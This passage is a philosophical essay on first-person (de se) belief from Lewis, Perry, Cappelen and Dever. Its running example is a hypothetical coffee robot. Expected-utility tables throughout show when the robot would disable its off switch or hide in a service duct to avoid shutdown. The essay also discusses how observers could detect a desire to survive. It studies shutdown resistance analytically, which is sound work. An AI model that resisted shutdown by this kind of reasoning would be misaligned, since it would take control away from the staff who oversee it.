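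On Lewis's own theory, Hume and Heimson ascribe the same property to themselves, but only Hume has it. Lewis wanted the object of a belief to depend only on what is in the believer's head, since we use it mainly to characterise the states that cause behaviour. He was sure that Perry's scheme worked as well as his, but he thought it was more complicated and doubted that the extra complexity had any benefit.

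Perry's first object has the apparent advantage of explaining agreement. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume, the psychiatrist doesn't come to think "I am Hume", but the two now agree about Heimson. Lewis explains this agreement without a second kind of belief. The psychiatrist ascribes to himself the property of dealing with a patient who is Hume. Because that patient is Heimson, the psychiatrist counts as believing of Heimson that he is Hume.

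In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) argue that Lewis's theory still has trouble explaining agreement. If Sam believes "I am sick" and tells you, you should be able to agree with Sam, but you can't do that by ascribing sickness to yourself. They argue that if the contents of beliefs are properties, then in many cases nobody could know which content to believe in order to agree with another person. They conclude that the contents of beliefs are propositions, but they also hold that self-ascribing a property is an important psychological relation, which a theory of propositions should explain. If they are right, Lewis was wrong about what a belief is, but unit 7 can still differ from the second robot in what it ascribes to itself.

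For the robots, Lewis's and Perry's theories lead to the same prediction. Ninan points out that Lewis's view preserves the general law that failed for Betty, because on that view she would share Al's belief only if she thought that the bear would leave if she herself rolled up. Perry would state the corresponding law for robots in terms of the states a robot is in, and Lewis in terms of the properties it ascribes to itself and wants to have. On both accounts, the robot's belief about the means is irreducibly *de se*, while its desire can be one that every robot in the building shares. Neither theory settles whether a particular robot wants the coffee fetched or wants to fetch it itself, because that depends on the goal its designers or its training gave it.

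## The coffee robot's choice, calculated for different desires

Watching unit 7 work is not enough to tell what it wants. A small calculation shows which changes to its situation would make different desires lead to different choices.

### Expected utility over centred worlds

Decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This is an average of how good the possible outcomes are, in which likelier outcomes count for more. Lewis keeps the rule but takes the average over centred worlds. For an action *a*, it can be written

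EU(*a*) = Σ *C*(*w*, *i* | *a*) × *u*(*w*, *i*)

where the sum runs over all centred worlds. As before, *u*(*w*, *i*) is the value the agent places on being individual *i* in world *w*. *C*(*w*, *i* | *a*) is its credence, or degree of belief, that it is that individual in that world, given that it does *a*.

If unit 7 knows its number, it has zero credence in being any other robot, so the sum covers only worlds centred on unit 7. A robot that did not know its number would have to divide its credence between several robots in the same world.

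Credences of the form "given that I do *a*" can mislead an agent when its action is a sign of something it does not cause. Causal decision theory avoids this problem. *Letters from Long Ago*, an essay about a correspondence with Lewis on that theory, describes a calculation that averages how good the option would be in each possible world, weighted by the agent's credence in that world. Both methods give the same answer for unit 7 if its choice is no evidence about whether staff will reach for the switch.

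### Unit 7 on its own

Suppose that if unit 7 leaves its switch alone, there is a 0.3 probability that staff will use it before the coffee arrives. If the robot keeps running, it delivers the coffee with probability 0.9, since it sometimes spills the cup. Disabling the switch takes time and lowers that probability to 0.88. If staff shut unit 7 down, nobody else brings the coffee.

With the impersonal goal, every world where the coffee reaches the desk has a utility of 1 and every other world has a utility of 0. The two actions then score:

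- Leave the switch: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63
- Disable the switch: 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88

Unit 7 should disable the switch, although its utility function has no term for unit 7, the switch or survival. The robot's survival affects the calculation only because the robot believes the coffee is more likely to arrive if the robot keeps running.

In general, disabling the switch is worthwhile when *s* × *d* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the probability of a shutdown, *d* is the chance that a running robot delivers, and *c* is the loss from disabling the switch. Here, *s* must be above about 0.022. Russell said that the agent in his toy problem would press its button however small the chance that the human would switch it off. That is right if the agent loses nothing by pressing the button, but unit 7 would not accept a loss of 0.02 to remove a 2% risk of shutdown.

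The more deliveries a shutdown would prevent, the more the robot has reason to sacrifice to disable the switch. If a shutdown before the first delivery would also prevent nine more with the same chance of success, disabling the switch would save an expected 2.7 cups rather than 0.27. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence a shutdown button later.

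*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on catastrophic risks from AI, states that, in general, an agent's objective favours continued operation only if a policy of continuing has a higher expected value than a policy of accepting interruption, after including the costs of both. The preprint also warns that a correlation is not enough to show this. Robots that stay on might deliver more coffee only because they work in quieter buildings, in which case keeping a robot on would not itself help.

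The other two desires lead to the same choice. Unit 7 might have the personal goal "I fetch the coffee". Since no other robot can fetch it, leaving the switch again scores 0.63 and disabling it scores 0.88. Or Unit 7 might have a final desire to survive, with a utility of 1 if it is still running at the end of the delivery period and 0 otherwise. Leaving the switch then scores 0.7 and disabling it scores 1.

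Altman (2026) argues in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* that, in most environments, an agent that maximises its expected time alive can behave identically to one that maximises some other reward, for which staying alive is merely useful. His claim holds for unit 7 working alone. But adding a stand-in, or waiting until the coffee has arrived, changes what the robot should do for some desires and not for others.

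### A stand-in at the counter

Suppose a second robot waits at the counter. If staff shut unit 7 down, the stand-in delivers the coffee with probability 0.9, and otherwise it stays where it is. For the impersonal goal:

- Leave the switch: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90
- Disable the switch: 0.88

Now unit 7 should leave the switch alone. It wants the coffee to arrive as much as before, but a shutdown no longer makes that less likely. If the stand-in's reliability is *r*, leaving the switch alone scores 0.63 + 0.3*r*, which equals the 0.88 for disabling it when *r* is about 0.83. With a less reliable stand-in, unit 7 should disable the switch.

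The stand-in doesn't change the figures for the other two desires. A coffee that another robot brings does not satisfy the desire that I fetch it, so for the personal goal the comparison is still 0.63 against 0.88. For the final desire to survive, it is still 0.7 against 1.

A robot with an impersonal goal may still interfere with its shutdown button, even if it has a good stand-in. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. According to his First Theorem, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that interfering with the button has no downside.

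If disabling the switch carried no penalty, unit 7 would do it whenever the stand-in's reliability, *r*, was below its own 0.9. The penalty of 0.02 lowers the threshold to 0.83. Between 0.83 and 0.9, unit 7 would prefer to stay on but would not accept the penalty to make sure of it. Above 0.9, it would prefer to be off. If the stand-in never fails, the coffee has a 0.93 chance of arriving when unit 7 leaves the switch alone, and unit 7 could raise this to 1 by shutting itself down.

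A stand-in also poses a problem for a formal argument that survival is useful for almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents whose goals are chosen at random. He compares situations by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that no longer exists can only do nothing, so it has just one lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival would preserve that option and perhaps add others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with strictly more options.

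He acknowledges that the step about doing nothing is an idealisation, and the stand-in shows how it can fail. If unit 7 survives and does nothing, nobody brings the coffee, because the stand-in moves only after a shutdown. If unit 7 could call the stand-in over while still running, it could get the stand-in's chance of success without shutting down, and Tarsney's assumption would hold again.

### After the coffee arrives

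Now suppose unit 7 knows it has put the cup on the desk. There is again a probability of 0.3 that staff will use the switch, now during the next hour, and disabling it can no longer affect the delivery. The impersonal goal scores 1 whatever unit 7 does, because the coffee has been fetched. The personal goal also scores 1, because "I fetched the coffee" stays true after a shutdown. But if unit 7 has a final desire to be running at the end of the hour, its expected score is still 0.7 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. Unit 7 therefore has a reason to disable the switch only if it has this final desire, which fits LeCun's prediction that a coffee robot would stop protecting itself once it had delivered.

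The table gives the expected utility of leaving the switch, followed by that of disabling it.

| What unit 7 wants | Alone, before delivery | With a stand-in of reliability 0.9, before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee is fetched (impersonal goal) | 0.63, 0.88: disable | 0.90, 0.88: leave | 1, 1: no reason to disable |
| I fetch the coffee (personal goal) | 0.63, 0.88: disable | 0.63, 0.88: disable | 1, 1: no reason to disable |
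| I keep running (final desire to survive) | 0.7, 1: disable | 0.7, 1: disable | 0.7, 1: disable |

If disabling the switch and leaving it alone are equally good, unit 7 may still disable it. Tarsney assumes that his agents choose at random between equally good options, and a coffee robot that did so would disable its switch after half of its deliveries, even with no interest in survival. Observers could break the tie by giving unit 7 a minor goal, such as saving its battery, that makes disabling the switch slightly worse.

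Valuing the saved battery would also help if the robot slightly doubted the delivery. Suppose unit 7 is only 99% sure that it found the right desk, and would have its usual chance of correcting a mistake. For either coffee goal, leaving the switch scores 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.63 = 0.9963, and disabling it scores 0.9988. If the robot has no other reason to leave the switch alone, this difference of 0.0025 is enough to make it disable the switch. If the saved battery is worth more than 0.0025 to the robot, it will leave the switch alone.

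### What an observer can infer

If unit 7 disables its switch when working alone but leaves it alone when a good stand-in is available, that is evidence for an impersonal goal. Both observations matter because a robot that cannot reach its switch will leave it alone whatever it wants. If unit 7 disables the switch despite the stand-in, it might have a personal goal or a final desire to survive, or it might have an impersonal goal and doubt the stand-in's reliability. The formula uses the robot's own probabilities, so if unit 7 thinks the stand-in is only 80% reliable, leaving the switch alone scores 0.87 and the robot will still disable it.

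If the robot disables its off switch after delivering the coffee, that suggests it still has an unfinished goal, which might be survival or tomorrow's coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another possibility, in which people want an agent to shut itself down, but the agent has come to treat progress towards shutdown as rewarding in itself. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward. The paper presents this as a way for an agent to treat self-preservation as an end in itself, but the desire to survive is still instrumental rather than final, because the agent stays on for the sake of the reward.

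Unit 7 could also have both desires, valuing the coffee's arrival at 1 and its own survival at *λ*. With the stand-in available, leaving the switch scores 0.90 + 0.7*λ* and disabling it scores 0.88 + *λ*, so the robot will disable the switch only if *λ* is above about 0.067. This test would miss a weaker desire to survive. After delivery, when disabling the switch has no downside, any positive *λ* is enough. Testing at that point is therefore a more sensitive way to detect a desire to survive, although a penalty for battery use would hide the weakest such desires.

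Both tests rely on an idea used to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not bother with the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

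Their definition counts resisting shutdown as something a coffee-fetching robot intends, because it is a step towards the coffee. The same holds for unit 7 with any of the three desires. If staff guaranteed not to shut it down as long as it left the switch alone, leaving the switch would be at least as good as disabling it, whichever desire it had. So we can know that a robot intends to keep running without knowing why. If staff instead guaranteed that someone would bring the coffee, only the robot with the impersonal goal would lose its reason to disable the switch. In practice, a reliable stand-in comes close to that guarantee.

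Ward and colleagues show that an observer can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour if the agent still chooses optimally when the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real robots may do neither, so a single odd choice would be weak evidence about what unit 7 wants.

Altman tries to tell the two kinds of agent apart even when their behaviour doesn't obviously differ. He feeds records of an agent's states, actions and rewards into a statistical model, and measures how strongly different parts of the model's internal representation depend on each other. He expects a stronger dependence if the agent wants to continue for its own sake. In simple simulated worlds where he had set the agents' objectives himself, the method classified every agent in the main test correctly, but in a separate check it wrongly flagged 40% of a control group designed to be difficult.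 The experiments are too small and artificial to show much about other systems. The method also can't separate two agents unless their records differ. Bringing in a stand-in, or waiting until after delivery, can create such a difference.

### Why a personal goal is not a desire to survive

Until the coffee arrives, a robot with a personal goal is as hard to reassure as one that simply wants to survive. Its survival is still a means to its goal, even though no other means is possible. A pianist who wants to play tonight's concert herself needs uninjured hands through the last piece, and a substitute wouldn't help. That doesn't show that she wants uninjured hands for their own sake, though she very likely does.

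The difference can show up before delivery if staff offer the robot a trade. Suppose unit 7 can take a faster route that gives it a 0.95 chance of delivering the coffee, but staff will certainly shut it down when it arrives. Or it can disable its switch, which gives it a 0.88 chance of delivering and keeps it running. With the personal goal, unit 7 compares 0.95 with 0.88 and takes the faster route. If it only wants to be running when the hour is up, it compares 0 with 1 and disables the switch.

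A robot that wanted only to survive might deliver coffee reliably, as a means to survival, if it believed that staff scrap idle robots. A robot that wanted to deliver as many cups as it could, for as long as anyone wanted coffee, could protect itself for years. But if it had to choose between delivering 300 cups in a month before being scrapped and delivering 200 cups over a year, it would choose the 300 cups.

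## An agent that does not know the shutdown is its own

Suppose ten identical delivery robots are restarting in a basement after a software update that wiped each robot's record of its own number. Someone has also painted over the numbers on their casings. One robot finishes first and reads the office's delivery schedule. Unit 7 has the coffee order and will set off when it gets a signal. There is a 0.3 probability that staff will shut unit 7 down before the coffee arrives, and no other robot will take over the order. The robot reading the schedule wants the coffee to arrive and doesn't care who brings it. It is unit 7, but, like the amnesiac Lingens reading his own biography, it doesn't know that it is reading about itself.

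To shut a robot down, a technician turns its numbered switch on a wall panel, then finds the robot with a tracker and presses a button on its casing. The robot whose switch is labelled 7 can prevent its shutdown by disabling that switch or by driving into a service duct too narrow for the technician to follow.

### Disabling the switch labelled 7

Disabling this switch keeps unit 7 running no matter which robot does it. With the same figures as before, this raises the coffee's chance of arriving from 0.63 to 0.9. For simplicity, we can treat the 0.02 deducted for disabling the switch as the value the robot places on the electricity used, measured in delivered coffees, so the deduction is the same whatever the robot's number is. The net gain is 0.9 − 0.02 − 0.63 = 0.25.

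Let *c* now stand for the robot's credence in "I am unit 7". The calculation doesn't include *c*, because the chance of getting the coffee depends on what happens to unit 7, whichever robot that is. A robot that was sure it was unit 4 would gain just as much by disabling the switch.

The robot does need a belief about the means: "If I disable the switch labelled 7, the coffee is more likely to arrive." Deflationists such as Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, deny that Perry's and Lewis's cases show anything of philosophical significance, and would say that even this belief needs no "I". On either view, the robot does not need to believe that it is the one the switch shuts down. It is like the lottery worker who posts the winnings to Mr Perry without realising that he is Mr Perry.

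The robot protects itself as it would protect any useful machine. If unit 4 had the order, the robot would disable unit 4's switch, and if the delivery depended on the lift, the robot would try to keep the lift running.

### Driving into the duct

Driving into the duct prevents the shutdown only if the robot is unit 7. The robot might believe that the coffee is more likely to arrive if unit 7 drives into the duct. That belief gives it a reason to send unit 7 a warning, but not a reason to drive there itself.

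In *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, Morgan (2023) accepts this point even though he thinks some actions require no first-person thought. He considers a woman called Ofra who gives money to Oxfam. If we knew only that she wanted Ofra to donate, we could still ask why this would lead her to act if she didn't know she was Ofra.

Even if the robot sees itself, it might not realize that the shutdown is its own. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher David Kaplan, in which a man watches someone in reflecting glass and sees that the person's trousers are on fire. The man is watching himself, so he already has a belief about himself, under the description "the one I am watching". But he doesn't yet think "my trousers are on fire", though Lewis expects that he soon will. Similarly, the robot might see a technician approaching a robot reflected in a window, and flash its lights to warn what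 it takes to be another robot.

So the robot will drive into the duct only if it gives some credence to being unit 7, but it doesn't need much. If it is unit 7, the duct gains 0.25, the same as disabling the switch. If it isn't, it wastes electricity worth 0.02. The expected gain is

*c* × 0.25 − (1 − *c*) × 0.02 = 0.27*c* − 0.02

The gain is positive when *c* is above about 0.074. With ten robots and no clues, *c* is 0.1 and the gain is 0.007, so the duct is just worth the electricity. It would still be worth it in a fleet of 13 robots, but not in one of 14.

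If the robot can reach the panel, it never does better by using the duct, because 0.27*c* − 0.02 is at most 0.25. The two are equally good only when *c* is 1. The robot's belief about the target therefore affects its choice only when something, such as a lock on the panel, keeps it from the switch.

Not knowing its number can also lead the robot to do things that make sense only if it is *not* unit 7. Suppose it could block the technician's way with its own casing. This would save another robot, but not itself. The expected gain is 0.27(1 − *c*) − 0.02, which is positive as long as *c* is below about 0.926. With *c* at 0.1, the gain is 0.223, so the robot would roll up to the technician to protect unit 7. Because it is unit 7, it would bring its own shutdown button within the technician's reach. Perry makes the same kind of mistake in the supermarket when he speeds up to catch the man in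 the mirror.

### The robot that wrongly thinks it is unit 7

A robot can also make the reverse error, like Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Perry points out that Heimson may have no correct description of himself, because every description he is willing to apply to himself fits Hume instead. Lewis adds that Heimson is not Hume in any possible world, but he can still ascribe the property of being Hume to himself, because Hume had that property and so it is a possible one.

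Suppose unit 4 restarts with unit 7's number in its memory. If asked which robot it was and what its orders were, it would describe unit 7. But when it concludes "if I drive into the duct, the coffee is more likely to arrive", it moves unit 4's wheels. It expects to gain 0.25 but loses 0.02, and the technician walks past the duct to the real unit 7.

If unit 4 disables the switch labelled 7 instead, its mistake doesn't harm the delivery, and the gain really is 0.25. But as long as it is certain that it is unit 7, the two options look equally good, so it has no reason to prefer the switch. A slight doubt would break the tie. At *c* = 0.99, the duct scores about 0.247 and the switch still scores 0.25.

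A robot can also be right about its number by luck. Morgan (2018), in *Accidentally about me*, discusses a case from Richard Kimberly Heck in which a doctor nicknames an amnesiac patient "George Orwell", hears that George Orwell wrote *1984*, and concludes that her patient wrote it. The patient happens to be the novelist, so her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge. Suppose our robot is in fact unit 7, but a clerk nicknamed it "Seven" because it was the seventh to arrive that morning. If it overheard that seven was due for a shutdown, it might drive into the duct and be right to, without knowing that it was unit 7. The calculation uses only the robot's credence, so a lucky guess has the same effect on its choice as knowledge.

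### Whether protecting oneself unknowingly is self-preservation

When the robot disables the switch labelled 7 without knowing its own number, it keeps itself running. Perry (2007), in *"Borges and I" and "I"*, finds an ambiguity in the words "about himself" that gives one reason to call this self-preservation. An amnesiac called George H. reads that George H. was born in Brooklyn. We wouldn't ordinarily say he has learned something about himself. But in one sense he has, because he has learned something about a certain person, and he is that person. In the same sense, the robot preserves itself, because it preserves a certain robot, and it is that robot.

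Biologists use "self" in an equally undemanding way. Perry (2016) thinks it makes sense to say that the immune system's job is to attack the non-self, and that it sometimes attacks the self. We can say this without supposing that white blood cells have beliefs about who they are. The undemanding sense also covers the office staff's main concern, that they can't turn the robot off.

One might object that self-preservation has to serve a desire about oneself. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Psychological Egoism*, Joshua May defines an egoistic desire as one that exclusively concerns one's own well-being. He adds that the desire must in some sense represent the person it concerns as oneself. In his example, John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help put it out, not knowing that he is looking at himself in a mirror. By this standard John's desire isn't egoistic,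 although he is the one who will benefit.

The robot's desire for coffee isn't egoistic either, but this can't be why its action fails to count as self-preservation. A robot that knew it was unit 7 and wanted only the coffee would also have no egoistic desire, yet most people would call it self-preservation if that robot disabled its switch. Both robots also treat themselves like any other useful machine, so that can't explain the difference.

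A better argument for "no" is that the ignorant robot protects itself by accident. Morgan makes a similar point about Ruth, who doesn't know who she is and takes a step backward. Suppose she intended that a certain philosopher's favourite author step backward, and she happens to be that author. Her body would carry out the intention only by luck, because the philosopher could easily have preferred someone else, and the intention would still have moved Ruth's body.

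The robot protects itself only by accident, although it is no accident that it protects unit 7, since the switch labelled 7 controls unit 7. If staff had numbered the robots differently, the same plan would have kept another robot running, and the coffee would have been served just as well. Morgan concluded from his argument that every intentional action requires a *de se* intention, a view he rejected in his 2023 paper. The robot example depends only on the narrower point about accident.

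This argument seems right about what the robot is trying to do. The robot intends that unit 7 keep running, but it has no intention it would express as "I will keep running." The case for "yes" is right about what the robot achieves, because Russell concluded that the machine would disable its off-switch, and a robot can do that without knowing whose switch it is.

### What the robot gains by learning its number

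Suppose the robot now finds a spot on its casing where the painter missed the 7. Its credence in "I am unit 7" rises to 1, and the expected gain from the duct rises from 0.007 to 0.25. The robot also gains other options, such as switching off its own tracking signal or saving its own battery for the delivery.

*Self-notions* helps explain the change. A self-notion stores information that one gets in ways that normally tell one about oneself, and it motivates actions whose success depends on oneself. Perry (2023) gives the example of Elwood, who feels hungry and sees a tray of food in front of him. The robot could read its own battery level and see that it was next to the panel before it knew that it was unit 7, but it stored what it had read about unit 7 separately. Once it connected the two sets of information, it could work out that the technician looking for unit 7 was coming towards *this*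 panel, and that it had better move.

If the panel is locked and only the duct is available, the robot has an instrumental reason to find out its number. With *c* at 0.1, driving into the duct without checking gains 0.007 of a coffee on average. A robot that checked first would use the duct only if it was unit 7, for an average gain of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The information is worth the difference, 0.018 of a coffee, so the robot should be willing to give up nearly as much to find a mirror as to drive into the duct.

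Learning that it is unit 7 changes the robot's credences but not its utilities. It already wanted unit 7 to keep running, and it can now want this in the first person, as "I keep running", but still only for the sake of the coffee. A person who realises that they are the one in danger may well acquire new fears. The coffee argument's premises don't include any such reaction, and the robot doesn't need one to start using the duct.

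A robot with a final desire to survive would have had that desire before it learned its number, and its choices would have depended on *c* from the start. The table compares the expected gains for robots that all value the electricity at 0.02.

| What the robot wants | Disable the switch labelled 7 | Drive into the duct |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee is fetched (impersonal goal) | 0.25 | 0.27*c* − 0.02 |
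| I fetch the coffee (personal goal) | 0.27*c* − 0.02 | 0.27*c* − 0.02 |
| I keep running (final desire to survive) | 0.3*c* − 0.02 | 0.3*c* − 0.02 |

Observers could use this to test what the robot wants by giving it clues about its number. All three robots would become more willing to use the duct as the clues improve, so that change alone wouldn't help observers tell them apart. But if the robot also becomes willing to go to more trouble over the switch labelled 7, it probably has a personal goal or a desire to survive. A robot that only wants the coffee fetched would go to the same trouble over that switch whether or not it was unit 7.

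## The case against any need for first-person thought

The robot in the basement could disable the switch labelled 7 without knowing that it was unit 7, but it still seemed to need the belief "if I disable the switch, the coffee is more likely to arrive." Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action without the First Person Perspective*, deny that an agent needs even this first-person belief. If they are right, the coffee argument could hold for a robot with no *de se* beliefs or desires.

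They argue against the claim that any explanation of an action is incomplete if it leaves out the agent's first-person thoughts. The claim covers every possible action, so a single counterexample would refute it. They suspect that people often act without thoughts about themselves, but they don't have to show that people usually do.

### François ducks

Someone is about to shoot François, and he ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am François", "I am about to be shot" and "if I duck, I will not be shot", and wants not to be shot himself. Cappelen and Dever replace these with three attitudes that anyone could have. François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants this not to happen, and believes that it won't happen if François ducks. They consider this explanation complete.

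The messy shopper case suggests an objection, which is that François could have all three attitudes and stay in his chair if he had forgotten who he was. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever answer cases like this with an example they call "messy Superman". When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, his new belief changes what he does, but it isn't a belief about himself. Morgan gives a similar case, in which someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to get one to Phosphorus. Both are names for Venus, but he won't launch the missile if he doesn't know that. So how people think of other things, and not only how they think of themselves, can affect what they do.

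This answer doesn't work for the bear case, because Al and Betty both know who everyone is. If they have the same impersonal beliefs and desires, something else has to explain why only Al rolls up.

### A robot with an action inventory

Cappelen and Dever argue that Al and Betty act differently because they can do different things. On their action inventory model, an agent's impersonal beliefs and desires produce impersonal intentions, such as the intention that Al roll up. Each agent constantly compares its intentions with an inventory of actions it can perform. When it notices a match, it acts. When there is no match, the intention produces no action. Al and Betty both intend that Al roll up, but only Al's inventory contains that action.

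Unit 7 could work in the same way:

1. It stores the goal that the coffee arrive, and the beliefs that staff are about to shut down unit 7 and that the coffee is more likely to arrive if unit 7 disables its switch.
2. From these it computes the intention "unit 7 disables unit 7's switch".
3. It searches a list of everything its motors can do, and finds an entry with the same words.
4. The match sends the commands stored under that entry to the arm.

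The second robot, on the top floor, can store the same goal and beliefs and compute the same intention. Its list contains only movements of its own body, so it finds no match for that intention and does nothing.

Cappelen and Dever offer the model only as a proof of concept, and add several other designs. One is a chief executive too distracted to know where anything is. He says "Beer!" and his assistants find one and bring it. Another is a robot called Robbie, whose map of the world shows him as one more object, tagged "R", though nothing in him represents which object he is. When he has to put a book on a table, his program finds the book nearest to R and activates the motions that close the distance between them. Once the programmers also give him goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be, Cappelen and Dever can't see what more his behaviour needs to count as action.

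They think their opponents often commit what they call the overrepresentation fallacy, which is to assume that if an action succeeds only because the agent stands in some relation to a thing, the agent must represent that relation. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that the tangent of a certain angle changes at a constant rate, but he needs no beliefs about tangents. Similarly, unit 7's plan works only if the arm it moves belongs to unit 7, but unit 7 may not need to believe that it does.

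However, the entries in unit 7's list do have to carry the right name. If the software update in the basement had also wiped the names from the list, the intention "unit 7 drives into the duct" would match nothing. If unit 4 restarted with unit 7's list, the same intention would move unit 4's wheels. The name on the list affects behaviour, and can be wrong, in the same way as the belief "I am unit 7". The basement robot was also willing to try the duct when its credence in being unit 7 was only 0.1. A list whose entries either match or don't can't reproduce that choice. The entries would need probabilities that went up when the robot found a 7 on its casing, and these would be hard to tell apart from degrees of belief about which robot it was.

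That is a problem for the model as a general theory, but Cappelen and Dever need only one case. A robot would be enough if its list had always contained the right name and it never had to work out who it was.

### The agent who thinks she is someone else

José Luis Bermúdez argues that impersonal explanations of action, which mention no first-person thoughts, are always incomplete. Morgan quotes his three premises in *Temporal indexicals are essential*. The first is that an explanation fails to capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have every attitude it mentions and still not act. The second is that an agent with all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes she is not the person those attitudes refer to. The third is that an agent could always have that belief.

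Cappelen and Dever think the first premise is too strict. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is some in it. That desire and belief explain her action, even though she could have had both while tied to a chair. She also wouldn't have picked up the glass if she had believed that this would lead to the torture of everyone on earth, but an explanation of her action doesn't have to mention that she lacked this belief. Cappelen and Dever say that an explanation can leave out "I am not François" in the same way.

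The comparison is not quite fair. Alex's belief about torture would give her a reason against lifting the glass, and her reason for lifting it would remain. If François believed he was someone else, he would no longer have any reason to duck.

Their better reply is that the second premise assumes every explanation refers to the agent. In another of their examples, Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to be hurt, so he closes the door. None of these attitudes is about Herman. Morgan points out that Herman isn't Nora, so it is good if he believes that he isn't.

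Bermúdez's second premise is true of the basement robot's plan for the duct, which is about unit 7, but not of its plan for the wall panel, which is about a switch.

A case from Ofra Magidor's paper *The Myth of the De Se* (2015) suggests that Herman need not also want to close the door himself. In Morgan's retelling, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and fishes in her pocket for a banknote. She has to move her shoulder to do this, but she has no intention about her shoulder, because processes below the level of conscious planning determine the movement. Magidor suggests that such processes might also determine that she fishes in her pocket. Ofra would then act directly on an intention about Oxfam, with no intention about herself.

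Unit 7 could similarly intend that the switch labelled 7 stop working, and leave its motor controller to calculate its joint angles. Its belief about the means would then be only "if that switch stops working, the coffee is more likely to arrive", which a clerk upstairs could share.

First-person thought may not be needed to explain why unit 7 acts and the clerk doesn't. If the clerk doesn't share unit 7's intention, that explains the difference. If both have it, each will act on it if they can, but the clerk is nowhere near the panel. Morgan argues that an intention can lead only the agent who has it to act, so it can explain who acts even if it doesn't mention anyone. He tests this by imagining that he takes control of another person's unconscious body and uses it to shoot the President. He concludes that he, not the other person, has acted.

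Clear human examples of action without first-person thought are hard to find, because adults easily notice what they intend. Someone who knows they intend that Oxfam receive a donation will naturally also intend to bring it about. Morgan replies that the second intention may be present without explaining anything. A robot that kept no record of its own intentions would be a clearer example than Ofra.

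### The same beliefs and different actions

In *In Defense of De Se Content* (2017), which Cappelen and Dever quote, Stephan Torre argues that a difference in ability cannot replace a difference in belief. In his example, David's trousers catch fire while Susan is nearby. David stops, drops and rolls, and Susan runs for a fire extinguisher. On the inventory model, they act differently because only David can perform the action "David stops, drops and rolls". But if Susan's neurons were wirelessly connected to David's motor cortex without her knowledge, she could make David do this too, and she would still run for the extinguisher.

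In a robot version of this case, engineers would give the top-floor robot a radio link to unit 7's arm but forget to update its software. The robot would be physically able to disable unit 7's switch, and would still intend that unit 7 disable it, but the arm would not move.

The natural explanation is that Susan doesn't know she can do it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes do things they don't believe they can do. An exhausted runner may be convinced that she can't finish an ultramarathon and finish it anyway. So they suppose that David doesn't believe he can roll either, and claim that he and Susan then have all the same attitudes, including the *de se* ones. If David still rolls and Susan still doesn't, even *de se* contents can't explain every difference in action. Cappelen and Dever suggest that habit explains this one, since Susan doesn't habitually move other people by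 magic or radio.

The two don't seem to match, because David still thinks "my trousers are on fire" and Susan doesn't. Cappelen and Dever expect this response, and complain that people let them stipulate that two agents share all their impersonal attitudes but then look for a further *de se* difference. But here the difference is already part of the case, since Torre describes the two beliefs when he sets it up.

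The suggestion about habit works better for the robots. The top-floor robot's software never sends commands over the radio link, so the arm stays still whatever the robot believes. The inventory must then list only the actions the software can command, which may be fewer than the hardware could perform.

Ninan objects that the model describes actions oddly. Betty can't perform "Al rolls up", but she can roll up, and people ordinarily count that as doing the same thing as Al. If she has Al's beliefs and desires, we still need to know why she doesn't roll up. Cappelen and Dever answer that no theory predicts actions under every description. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires needn't both do something dangerous, because one may be in a safer place. Their own law is that agents with the same beliefs, desires *and available actions* will do the same things, where each action's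 description names the agent.

This law doesn't capture what two hikers have in common if separate bears are chasing them and both roll up. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever suggest grouping people whose beliefs and desires match except for which agent they specify. But if we delete Al's name from his belief "if Al rolls up, the bear will leave", what remains is very close to the property that Lewis says Al ascribes to himself. We must also keep Al's name when the belief is Betty's, so we have to know whose belief it is. The sceptics can treat this as a way for observers to classify agents, which doesn't require the agents to have any special thought, but it distinguishes Al from Betty in the same way Lewis did.

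### An inner name that moves the body

Another kind of sceptic accepts that agents need a special way of thinking about themselves but denies that it works like the word "I". Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, argues that such a thought has an ordinary meaning and is special only because of its psychological role.

To understand a use of "I", you must already know who produced it. Suppose you get a postcard from Alvin in Barcelona that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". You know that Alvin wrote it and that you are holding it, but you can't work out from this where he is now or how to reach him. Millikan concludes that the relation between an indexical and what it refers to does not, in general, help anybody act.

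Ruth Millikan calls her own way of thinking about herself "@RM", her "active self-name". It is connected to her abilities, so she can directly control the person it names. She might also have an ordinary name for the same person that lacked this connection, for example if she had amnesia and read about a Ruth Millikan in the newspaper. In her view, "@RM" is not an indexical, because it refers to her whenever she uses it. She doesn't have to check whose head it is in to know whom it means, as she would have to check who wrote a postcard to know whom "I" means.

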